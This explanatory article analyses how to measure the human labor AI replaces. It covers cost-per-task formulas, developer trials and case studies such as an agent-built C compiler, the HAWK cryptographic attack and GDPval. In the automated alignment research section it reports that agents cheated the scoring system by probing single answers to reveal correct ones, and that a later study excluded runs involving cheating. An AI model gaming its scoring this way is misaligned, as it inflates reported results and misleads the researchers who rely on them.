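# Measuring how much human labor AI replaces: cost-per-task claims and controlled studies

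## What does it mean for AI to replace labor on a task?

Research on AI and work compares the money or time a task takes with AI to what it would have taken without. Results from economists, AI companies and independent research groups range from work done at a small fraction of the human price to work that takes longer with AI. They differ partly because models, workers and kinds of work differ, and partly because people use the same name for different measurements.

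Most of the careful measurements come from software development, which is also a large part of what AI companies' researchers do. If AI shortens their work, the next model may arrive sooner and shorten the work again. METR (2026), the nonprofit research institute behind the main trials, considers the size of this effect a critical open question. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Faster coding does not speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its activity figures. Still, forecasting when AI research will run largely without people requires knowing how much human labor AI replaces now.

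### Tasks, and three ways AI enters them

A task is a piece of work with a recognizable end, such as fixing one bug or drafting one memo. Economists study tasks because a job is made up of many of them, and technology seldom takes over all of them at once. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a smartphone. Producing one involves designing it, making the chips, assembling the parts, checking the quality and marketing the result, and a firm can assign each step to people or machines separately. Because jobs contain many tasks, a speedup on one task is usually smaller over a whole job. If AI triples a person's speed on a task that fills one hour of an eight-hour day, it saves forty minutes and raises their speed over the whole day by about 9%.

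Dividing work into tasks is partly a matter of choice, and METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring productivity that economics has no standard way to do it. This is a problem for any study that counts finished tasks, because a developer who uses AI may split the same work into smaller tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) addressed this by asking developers to list their tasks in advance, none longer than about two hours.

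AI literally replaces human labor on a task only when it does the whole task, leaving a person just to write the instruction and look at the result. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that handle customer inquiries human agents used to answer. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Their best tools then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are several generations behind today's models. Respondents may also have understood "fully delegate" differently, some as work that needs no checking and others as work that needs only a light check.

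More often, at least in that survey, AI helps a person who stays in charge and checks the output along the way. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this kind of technology to a better drill, which makes a worker more productive only at drilling. In practice, help is hard to separate from whole-task replacement. At OpenAI, over half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that AI completed successfully in the six months to July 2026 needed at least one human intervention. That statistic doesn't distinguish tasks that needed one correction, which is close to replacement, from tasks that needed twenty.

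AI can also make a task worth doing that nobody did before. Anthropic's staff mentioned interactive data dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs to untidy code, and they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* spelled out the condition: no one would have done the work if Claude had not. Such work may be useful, but it replaces nobody's labor. An accountant who prices the dashboard at what a programmer would have charged for it will nonetheless record a large saving. METR has a name, "Cadillac tasks", for work that people take on only because AI made it cheap and that is worth much less than its old price. For this reason it separates speed gains on the tasks people used to do from speed gains on the tasks they now choose, and both from gains in the value of what they produce. (Labor economists also speak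 of "new tasks", but they mean new work for people, such as the technical jobs that computer-assisted design brought with it.)

Evidence about one of these cases is weak evidence about the others. When METR had AI agents work alone to shorten the training of a small language model, it warned that the results covered only autonomous work. A person and an agent together might do much better than either alone or, as in the early 2025 trial, worse than the person alone.

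### Agents and inference cost

A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an AI agent takes actions itself. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model inside a loop that observes its surroundings, plans, uses tools and checks the outcome. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can describe a strategy and an agent can place the trades. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Agents vary in how much they can do without a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) includes only systems that can do most tasks independently but still rely on a person for critical decisions. At Anthropic in 2025, the company's coding agent took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

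With agents, the time a task takes can differ from the time a person spends working on it. An agent may work for three hours while its user attends a meeting, and one user can run several agents at the same time. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The developer trials count the hours the developer worked, but METR (2026) reports that some participants in its second trial found those hours hard to state because they did unrelated work while waiting for the agent.

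Inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers charge outside customers a price per token. Inference cost is the number of tokens a task uses multiplied by that price. An agent working on a large project can use many tokens. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 each. OpenAI valued this use at its public prices, which may differ from what the computing costs the company. Inference cost also leaves out the person's time for instructions and review, and any other computing the agent orders, such as experiments. In most of METR's runs on the small language model, experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost.

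### No-AI time

Measuring how much labor AI saved on a task requires knowing how long the same person would have taken without AI. Nobody can observe this no-AI time once the person has done the task with AI, and having them repeat it by hand doesn't help because they already know the answer. Researchers therefore estimate the no-AI time by asking the worker, an outsider or a language model, or they compare averages across many tasks.

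Individual estimates of how long a task will take can be far off. One developer in the trial by Becker and colleagues planned to fix a function that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into several sentences, one for each exclamation mark. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to the no-AI group, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Larger samples also show that estimates of task time are imprecise. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) includes a check on 1,000 software tasks with logged working times. The developers' own estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the logged times, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw only the title and description of each task, reached 0.44. METR (2026) had a language model estimate no-AI time from records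 of work with a coding agent. In a check on only 34 records, its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates. An error in the estimated no-AI time changes the calculated speedup by the same factor. If a task took half an hour with AI and would have taken one hour without, AI doubled the person's speed, but an estimate of two hours would make the speedup look fourfold.

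The estimate also depends on whose time is being estimated. METR's model estimated how long "an experienced software engineer" would need, but people mostly do work they specialize in and are faster at it than a general expert, so the estimate can be too high. Outside a person's specialty, it can be too low. One of Anthropic's engineers, who normally works on server code, built a complex user interface with Claude and doubted that it would have been possible alone. For that engineer, the time without AI is very long or undefined, while an interface specialist might have needed far less.

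When AI does a task from start to finish, the time the task takes people without AI becomes a measure of its size. METR grades the tasks it uses to test AI agents by how long they take people, but these estimates also change. METR (2026) revised the collection in January 2026, bringing it to 228 tasks and changing the human time estimates for 26 of them.

### Time change and speed multiplier

Studies report effects on two scales. Time change is the percentage by which AI alters the time a task takes:

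time change = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

A positive time change means the task took longer with AI, and a negative one means it took less time. The speed multiplier is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, which equals 1 ÷ (1 + the time change as a decimal). A 19% increase in time therefore gives 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x, and an 18% decrease gives 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x.

| Time change | A one-hour task takes | Speed multiplier |
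|---|---|---|
| +100% | 120 minutes | 0.5x |
| +19% | 71 minutes | 0.84x |
| 0% | 60 minutes | 1x |
| −18% | 49 minutes | 1.22x |
| −50% | 30 minutes | 2x |
| −67% | 20 minutes | 3x |
| −80% | 12 minutes | 5x |
| −90% | 6 minutes | 10x |

As a speedup multiplier grows, each equal increase saves less additional time. A 3x speedup cuts the time a task takes by 67%. Going from 5x to 10x doubles the multiplier but saves only six more minutes on a task that took an hour without AI.

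A third common measure is how much more a person gets done in the same time. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated their own average gain at 50%. That is a 1.5x multiplier, and if the whole gain came as saved time, tasks would take 33% less time. METR also uses this measure in its note on measuring productivity. In its example, a workload that used to take an engineer eight hours takes six with AI, which METR records as a 33% gain and which is equivalent to a 25% reduction in time.

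A positive percentage from METR can mean either slower or faster work. In its trial reports, +19% means that developers were slower, while in the productivity note +33% means that the engineer was faster. METR also reports "a speedup of -18%" in its second trial, which sounds like a slowdown but means that tasks took 18% less time, a multiplier of 1.22x. Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that "speedup" is a "mild abuse of language" for a quantity that measures time, not speed.

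### Trials, intervals and selection

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets AI, or which tasks do. Comparisons between users and non-users are hard to interpret without randomization, because eager users may already have been quick workers and people tend to give AI the work that suits it. Randomization spreads such differences about equally over both groups, so a gap in average time reflects either AI or luck. Becker and colleagues flipped a simulated coin for almost every one of 246 tasks that 16 developers had listed. The average time on the no-AI tasks estimates how long the other tasks would have taken on average without AI, but not how long any single task would have taken. The trial measured the effect of allowing AI, since developers in the AI group could choose not to use it when they expected no help from it.

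A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how much the estimate could vary by chance. Researchers conventionally use a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The estimate of +19% had an interval from +2% to +39%, or from 0.98x down to 0.72x. The whole range indicates a slowdown, though possibly a very small one. Among the developers who returned for the second trial, METR estimated −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%, which is consistent with anything from a 1.6x speedup to a slight slowdown. An interval accounts only for chance, so if the trial included the wrong people or tasks, even a narrow interval can miss the true effect.

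That second problem is a selection effect, which occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Random assignment cannot correct for this because those tasks never entered the trial, so the trial probably understates how much time AI saves. Records of AI use err in the other direction because they contain only the tasks that people chose to give to AI, which are the ones where they expected it to help. Surveys are also subject to selection because people choose whether to reply. When METR asked technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had raised the value of their work, about 2% of the people it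 emailed replied.

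## What do claims about cheap AI work leave out?

Claims that AI did a day's work for a few dollars usually compare the inference cost alone with the wages of a person who does the same task. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of AI on paid professional work, produced well-known ratios of this kind. But a person still has to write the instructions, check the result, and do the task by hand if the result is not good enough. Including the cost of that time can turn a ratio of 80 to 1 into a saving of about 5%.

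### The cost of one attempt

Consider a programmer who lets AI try a task once and does it by hand if the AI fails. The full task cost depends on six quantities:

- w: what an hour of the programmer's time costs
- H: the no-AI time, in hours
- s: the time it takes to write the instructions
- r: the time it takes to review the result
- c: the inference cost
- p: the success rate, or the chance that the result is good enough to use

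Without AI, the task costs wH. With AI, the attempt always costs w(s + r) + c. It fails with probability 1 − p, and the programmer then does the task by hand for another wH. On average, therefore:

full task cost = w(s + r) + c + (1 − p)wH

Suppose the programmer costs $100 an hour and would need four hours to do the task by hand, so the task costs $400 without AI. With AI, the programmer spends 15 minutes writing instructions and 30 minutes reviewing the result, and inference costs $5. The ratio of human cost to inference cost is 80 to 1. But the programmer's 45 minutes cost $75, which brings the attempt to $80, so even an AI that never failed would cut the cost only to one-fifth.

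| Success rate p | Attempt | Average cost of redoing failures by hand | Full task cost | Saving against $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $80 | $360 | $440 | 0.91x (a loss) |
| 0.2 | $80 | $320 | $400 | 1x |
| 0.25 | $80 | $300 | $380 | 1.05x |
| 0.5 | $80 | $200 | $280 | 1.43x |
| 0.8 | $80 | $80 | $160 | 2.5x |
| 1 | $80 | $0 | $80 | 5x |

AI pays only when p is above 0.2. The break-even point is the cost of the attempt divided by the cost of doing the task by hand:

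break-even p = (s + r) ÷ H + c ÷ (wH)

In the example, human time contributes 0.1875 to this threshold and inference only 0.0125, so cheaper inference would change little. At a success rate of 0.5, free inference would raise the saving from 1.43x to 1.45x, while cutting the review to 15 minutes would raise it to 1.57x. Task length also matters. A 45-minute task costs $75 by hand, less than the attempt, so AI cannot save money at any success rate. A task of two eight-hour days costs $1,600 by hand, and the threshold falls to 5% if instructions and review take no longer than before. However, few people could properly check two days of work in half an hour.

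The formula assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing useful behind, but the programmer can often keep part of it. If that part halves the remaining work, the full task cost at p = 0.5 falls from $280 to $180. In other cases the programmer spends an hour correcting the agent before giving up, and the attempt costs more than planned. The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for the agent, which is fair only if the programmer has something else to do.

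### Retries and missed errors

After a failure, the programmer can let the AI try again with the same instructions instead of taking over. Each attempt costs $55 for review and inference. If each has an independent 50% chance of success, the programmer needs two attempts on average. The average task cost is then $25 for the instructions plus 2 × $55, or $135, nearly a threefold saving.

Failures are often not independent, because the task itself may cause them. The instructions may be ambiguous, or one step may be beyond the model. Suppose the AI always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The success rate is still 0.5, but retries achieve nothing. A programmer who allows one retry before taking over pays $307.50 on average, compared with $280 with no retry. If failures were independent, the same policy would cost $207.50. In this example, a retry is worth its cost if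 it has more than about a 14% chance of succeeding after the first attempt has failed.

Retries become much cheaper when automated tests can reject bad results. The programmer reviews only the result that passes, so a failed attempt costs $5 instead of $55. Even at a success rate of 5%, with independent failures, the AI needs twenty attempts on average, which cost $100. The full task costs $175, a saving of 2.3x. But somebody has to build the tests. If that takes ten hours, it costs $1,000, which is too much for a single four-hour task but adds only $10 per task if a hundred similar tasks share the tests.

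All of this assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If some results look acceptable and contain an error that comes to light later, the formula needs another term:

cost of missed errors = p × (share of accepted results with such an error) × (cost of one error)

Suppose the success rate is 0.8, 5% of accepted results contain an error the reviewer missed, and each error costs $2,000 to find and repair. This adds $80 to the full task cost and reduces the saving from 2.5x to 1.67x. People working by hand make mistakes too, so the calculation should include only the cost of the extra errors from AI. The number of extra errors is hard to know at the time because the reviewer has missed them.

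### Public prices and running costs

Companies seldom publish what it costs them to run a model. The public price can be well above that cost, because it usually has to contribute to training and profit as well as cover chips and electricity. The price can also be below the cost if a developer is trying to win customers. OpenAI valued its researchers' agent use at public prices, which may still be a reasonable measure of the cost to the company if chips are scarce, because OpenAI cannot sell the computing power its researchers use.

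An unreleased model has no public price. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of the company's Astra model had found on long-standing open problems. OpenAI priced the work at roughly $2,000, using the rates for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra needs more computing per token than Sol, the real cost was higher.

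Readers disagreed about what the $2,000 covered. In the wording that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, it is the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which suggests about $200 per problem. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) read it as a limit of $2,000 per problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. The $2,000 covered only finding the arguments. People then worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and OpenAI gave no cost for their time.

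OpenAI gave no dollar figure for a much larger batch of mathematics in October 2026, but reported that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) converted this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. A tenfold uncertainty about the price matters much more when inference is nearly the whole published cost, as it is in the best-known claims of 2026, than in the programmer's case, where inference is $5 out of $80.

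Dividing the claimed cost of AI work by an hourly wage gives the number of human hours the same money would buy. AI was cheaper only if people working without it would have needed more hours than that number plus the hours people spent on instructions, tests and review.

| Claim (2026) | Published or estimated cost | Human hours this buys at $100 an hour | Who estimated the human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
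| C compiler | just under $20,000 | 200 | The project's author, without a figure |
| Automated alignment research | about $18,000 | 180 | Nobody |
| Attack on HAWK | about $100,000 | 1,000 | Nobody |
| October mathematics results | $100 to $1,000 per result | 1 to 10 | Nobody |

### The tests around a C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processors.

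The cost of just under $20,000 covers those tokens at public prices. It leaves out Carlini's own work, which was considerable. Most of it went into finding good test suites, writing scripts that checked the results, and adding new tests when the agents went wrong. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini built an automatic check that stopped this. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, the standard free compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. This narrowed each failure to a few files, so the agents could divide the work again. The cost also excludes Carlini's attempts at the same project with earlier Claude models.

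Carlini estimated that the total was a fraction of what the compiler would have cost to write without AI, but gave no number. That is believable. If Carlini spent two full working weeks on the tests, which is a guess, the money and the time together equal 280 hours, and one person would struggle in seven weeks to write a compiler that builds Linux. But a fair estimate of the time needed without AI should assume an equally limited compiler. This one relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its code runs more slowly than GCC's does with all optimizations off, and Carlini does not consider it a replacement for a real compiler. Willison (2026) reported that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code, was generally impressed, and placed it closer to a competent textbook compiler than to an experimental research one.

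Nobody would have paid a person to write the compiler, though, because GCC is free. Like the dashboards that Anthropic's staff built, it replaced no one's labor. Carlini intended it as a test of what the models could barely do. The result shows that in early 2026 agents could complete most of a large software project on their own when they had a nearly perfect set of tests and a working program to compare with. It is weaker evidence about projects that have neither. The work also included a clear case of failures that were not independent. Opus 4.6 could not fit one component into the 32 kilobytes that Linux allows, and the output stayed above 60 kilobytes although Carlini tried hard to fix this and other limitations.

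### Agent hours and researcher hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 combined hours cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

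According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the $18,000 covers both tokens and the cost of training models in the experiments, so it is a fuller count than the compiler's. It does not cover building the three sets of test data, which Wen and colleagues say took substantial effort, mostly to make them hard to cheat on. It also does not cover choosing a different research direction for each agent, even though agents with assigned directions did much better than agents without.

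An agent's hour and a researcher's hour are not the same amount of work, so the agents' $22 an hour can't be compared directly with a researcher's pay. If the two researchers each worked seven eight-hour days, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, a rate that Anthropic's collaborators paid human researchers in a later study. On those assumptions, the agents got a much higher score for about the same money. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, because the two researchers stopped after a week and were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones.

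The score should be treated with some caution because the agents could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. One trick was to change the answer to a single question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, so they tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not worked on. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. When the team applied a top-performing method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The study shows that agents can search very effectively for solutions to a research problem that a computer can score, but not that $18,000 buys a method a company can use.

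*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compares an hourly rate of about $4 for an agent with $150 for a human researcher, a ratio of almost 38 to 1. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception. The $4 covers only inference. Each method also needed about half an hour of training on a high-end Nvidia chip, and a separate AI monitor read its code before it ran.

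Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours, worth up to $1,200 at the same rate. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could test and revise theirs for up to 48 hours. We therefore can't infer much from the comparison about how many dollars of human research an agent replaces. Chen and colleagues treat it as evidence for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks and agents searching for methods. Checking also adds to the cost, because the team had to detect and exclude the 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs that involved cheating.

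### Checking an attack

A team including researchers at Leiden University designed HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that one of its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview, an episode that Leiden's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also recounts. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Restoring the original security would require keys twice as long, which removes much of the method's appeal.

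Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and an estimated $100,000 at public prices. That figure leaves out the time of the researcher, who worked with Claude over a week. At $100 an hour, a full week would cost $4,000, or 4% of the inference cost. Human labor is therefore a small part of the cost here, though it was most of the cost of the programmer's four-hour task. The attack was also not obviously cheap, since the inference alone cost as much as 25 weeks of full-time work by a specialist at the same rate.

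Anthropic did not estimate how long people would have needed to find the attack. The two years of review don't tell us, because the reviewers had other candidates to examine and never found it. A specialist who did nothing else might have found it in a month, or not at all. Two things suggest that a person could have found it. Earlier researchers had already proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack. And *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, argues that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics.

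Reviewing the HAWK attack took little work because the attack can be run. A skeptic can choose a secret key, start the program and see whether it finds the key, which takes a few hours on a weakened version that HAWK's designers had set as a challenge. In the same month, Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, again for about $100,000. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic put the time for checking the result and preparing the paper at several hundred hours. If that was 300 hours, at $100 an hour it adds $30,000 to the cost.

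Claude found a real weakness in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed, at a cost of about $100,000. This one success doesn't show the average cost of a search. Anthropic described the attacks on HAWK and AES as its strongest, and its searches on several other methods produced only modest improvements, for which it gave no costs.

### How many problems the model tried

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI reported an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The instructions took very little work, since OpenAI obtained most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Some results, including a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from this standard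 procedure and may have taken much more computing.

The release is more informative than the ten results of the summer because OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had given the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported a total of about 4,000, so the success rate was about 9%, or 372 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or about 6% of those it tried.

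The three hours are an average over results, so they exclude the problems on which the model produced none. There were almost 11 attempts for each result. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the cost per result rises from roughly $100–$1,000 to $1,100–$10,800, and the cost per full solution is $1,700–$17,000. Failed attempts could have cost more if the agent kept going until it reached a limit, or less if it gave up early.

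The formula for the programmer's task doesn't apply to open problems, because nobody steps in to do the work by hand when the AI fails. The cost of a success is instead the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. The human cost is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how long a person would need to solve a problem that nobody has solved. If, for illustration, a specialist would need a year, or 2,000 hours, at $100 an hour, the work would cost $200,000, more than ten times the highest of the estimates above. AI can therefore be cheaper even with a low success rate when the task is very long and the attempts are cheap.

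People still have to review the results. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For these, people only need to check that the formal statement of the problem matches the original. That statement is nine lines long for the 199-page zeta function paper. Where there is no Lean proof, a specialist has to read the argument, and no published cost includes that time.

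OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because of a sign error that had been missed. It also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

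### What a single success proves

A verified success is enough to prove that a capability exists. The HAWK attack proves that AI can find a flaw in a method that experts have reviewed for two years, however many attempts failed. A randomized trial cannot prove this, because it estimates the average effect on ordinary tasks, usually with tools that are out of date by the time the results appear. Carlini wanted to learn what models can barely do now to prepare for what they will do reliably later. Repeating the same project with each new model gave a rough trend. Earlier Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large project, and Opus 4.6's compiler compiled Linux.

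A success shows that AI can do a task, but it provides much less information about the success rate, and so about cost. A solution found in a thousand attempts shows the same capability as one found in a single attempt, but costs a thousand times as much in inference. When a program can check the result, as with an attack that runs or a proof in Lean, many failures are acceptable, and AI may be useful even if it rarely succeeds. When a person has to read every attempt, as with a legal memo or a change to a large software project, the success rate has to be high before AI saves anything.

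A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence about its ability than a success. At first Claude would not work seriously on AES because it thought nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and its early runs found nothing. The researcher told it that models tend not to try when they think a problem is impossible. Claude then reorganized its team of agents to look for new ideas, and the researcher sent a few more short messages of encouragement. Within days Claude had found the improved attack. Anyone who had stopped after the early runs would have concluded that it could not.

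## How do AI and human costs compare on the same paid work?

Most of the claims from 2026 don't include a price for the human work. A few studies give people and AI the same paid tasks and price both. In most of these studies, inference costs far less than wages, but the saving depends mainly on how often the AI's work is good enough to use, which varies enormously between studies.

### Professional tasks in GDPval

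OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. The occupations are in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and most of the work is done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on something they had produced at work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

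The professionals reported how long each task had taken them, and others in the same occupation checked the figure. The team multiplied this time by the occupation's median US wage. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published took an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) and cost an average of $361, or about $54 an hour. These figures are approximate because the times are self-reported, and another table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same tasks. The median wage is also probably too low for people with so much experience, which would make AI's savings look smaller than they are.

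Other experts in the occupation then compared the unlabeled human and AI deliverables, spending over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess which was which, because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name and Claude often wrote in the first person. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI could not obtain costs for other companies' models, so its price comparison covers only its own models. The best of these was GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%.

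GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and used about 76 cents of inference, which made it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues then added the cost of review and of redoing failures by hand. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average, which cost $86. The average cost with GPT-5 is then:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

This is a saving of 1.18x. If the professional instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, each success takes about 2.6 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.39), and the saving is 1.63x.

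| Model | Win rate | Human cost ÷ inference cost | One attempt, then by hand | Attempts until one is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172x | 0.90x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480x | 1.13x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474x | 1.18x | 1.63x |

The ratio of human cost to inference cost is highest for GPT-4o, the only model that loses money once review is included. As models improved, they used more inference and this ratio fell by a factor of eleven, but the saving after review rose. Review costs 24% of what the task costs by hand, so a model with a win rate below 24% cannot save money. Even a model that always won would cut costs by only about 4.2x unless people also spent less time reviewing.

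Some of the assumptions behind the 1.18x understate the saving from AI. The calculation counts every AI deliverable that loses to the professional's as worthless, but some of these are still usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and the rest as acceptable or better than the professional's. If only that 29% had to be redone, the saving would be about 2.4x, although the client would sometimes get weaker work. The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking the professional's deliverable, which an employer would normally do.

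Other assumptions favor AI. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to write the request, and GDPval's requests are detailed. Half an hour of writing at the same wage would reduce the saving from 1.18x to 1.08x. When the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the damage these would do.

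### Freelance projects with known prices

The Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects instead of tasks written for a test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After checks and a few additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The freelancers reported what each project had cost and how long it had taken. The average project cost $633 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour, and the median cost was $200.

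Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They agreed 94% of the time. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 did so on 1.7%, although it had won 39% of the comparisons in GDPval.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. GDPval consists mostly of documents, while many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound. Agents delivered corrupted files, and eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Both tests are still easier than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores to track real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a profession (*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review by the research group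 Epoch AI). The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

Scores have risen quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for that model and 21.3% for the next best model it compared. Some of the increase comes from changes in how the evaluators ran the agents. When the benchmark launched, each agent had $30 per project, according to its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By the summer of 2026, an agent had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticized its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

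These budgets give a rough estimate of what a client would pay if they let AI try every project once and hired the freelancer whenever it failed. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that every attempt uses the whole budget and that success does not depend on the project's price. They also use Fable 5's budget for Fable 5.2, which is a guess.

| Model | Success rate | Budget per project | Average cost per project | Saving against $633 |
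|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $643 | 0.98x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $630 | 1.00x |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $683 | 0.93x |
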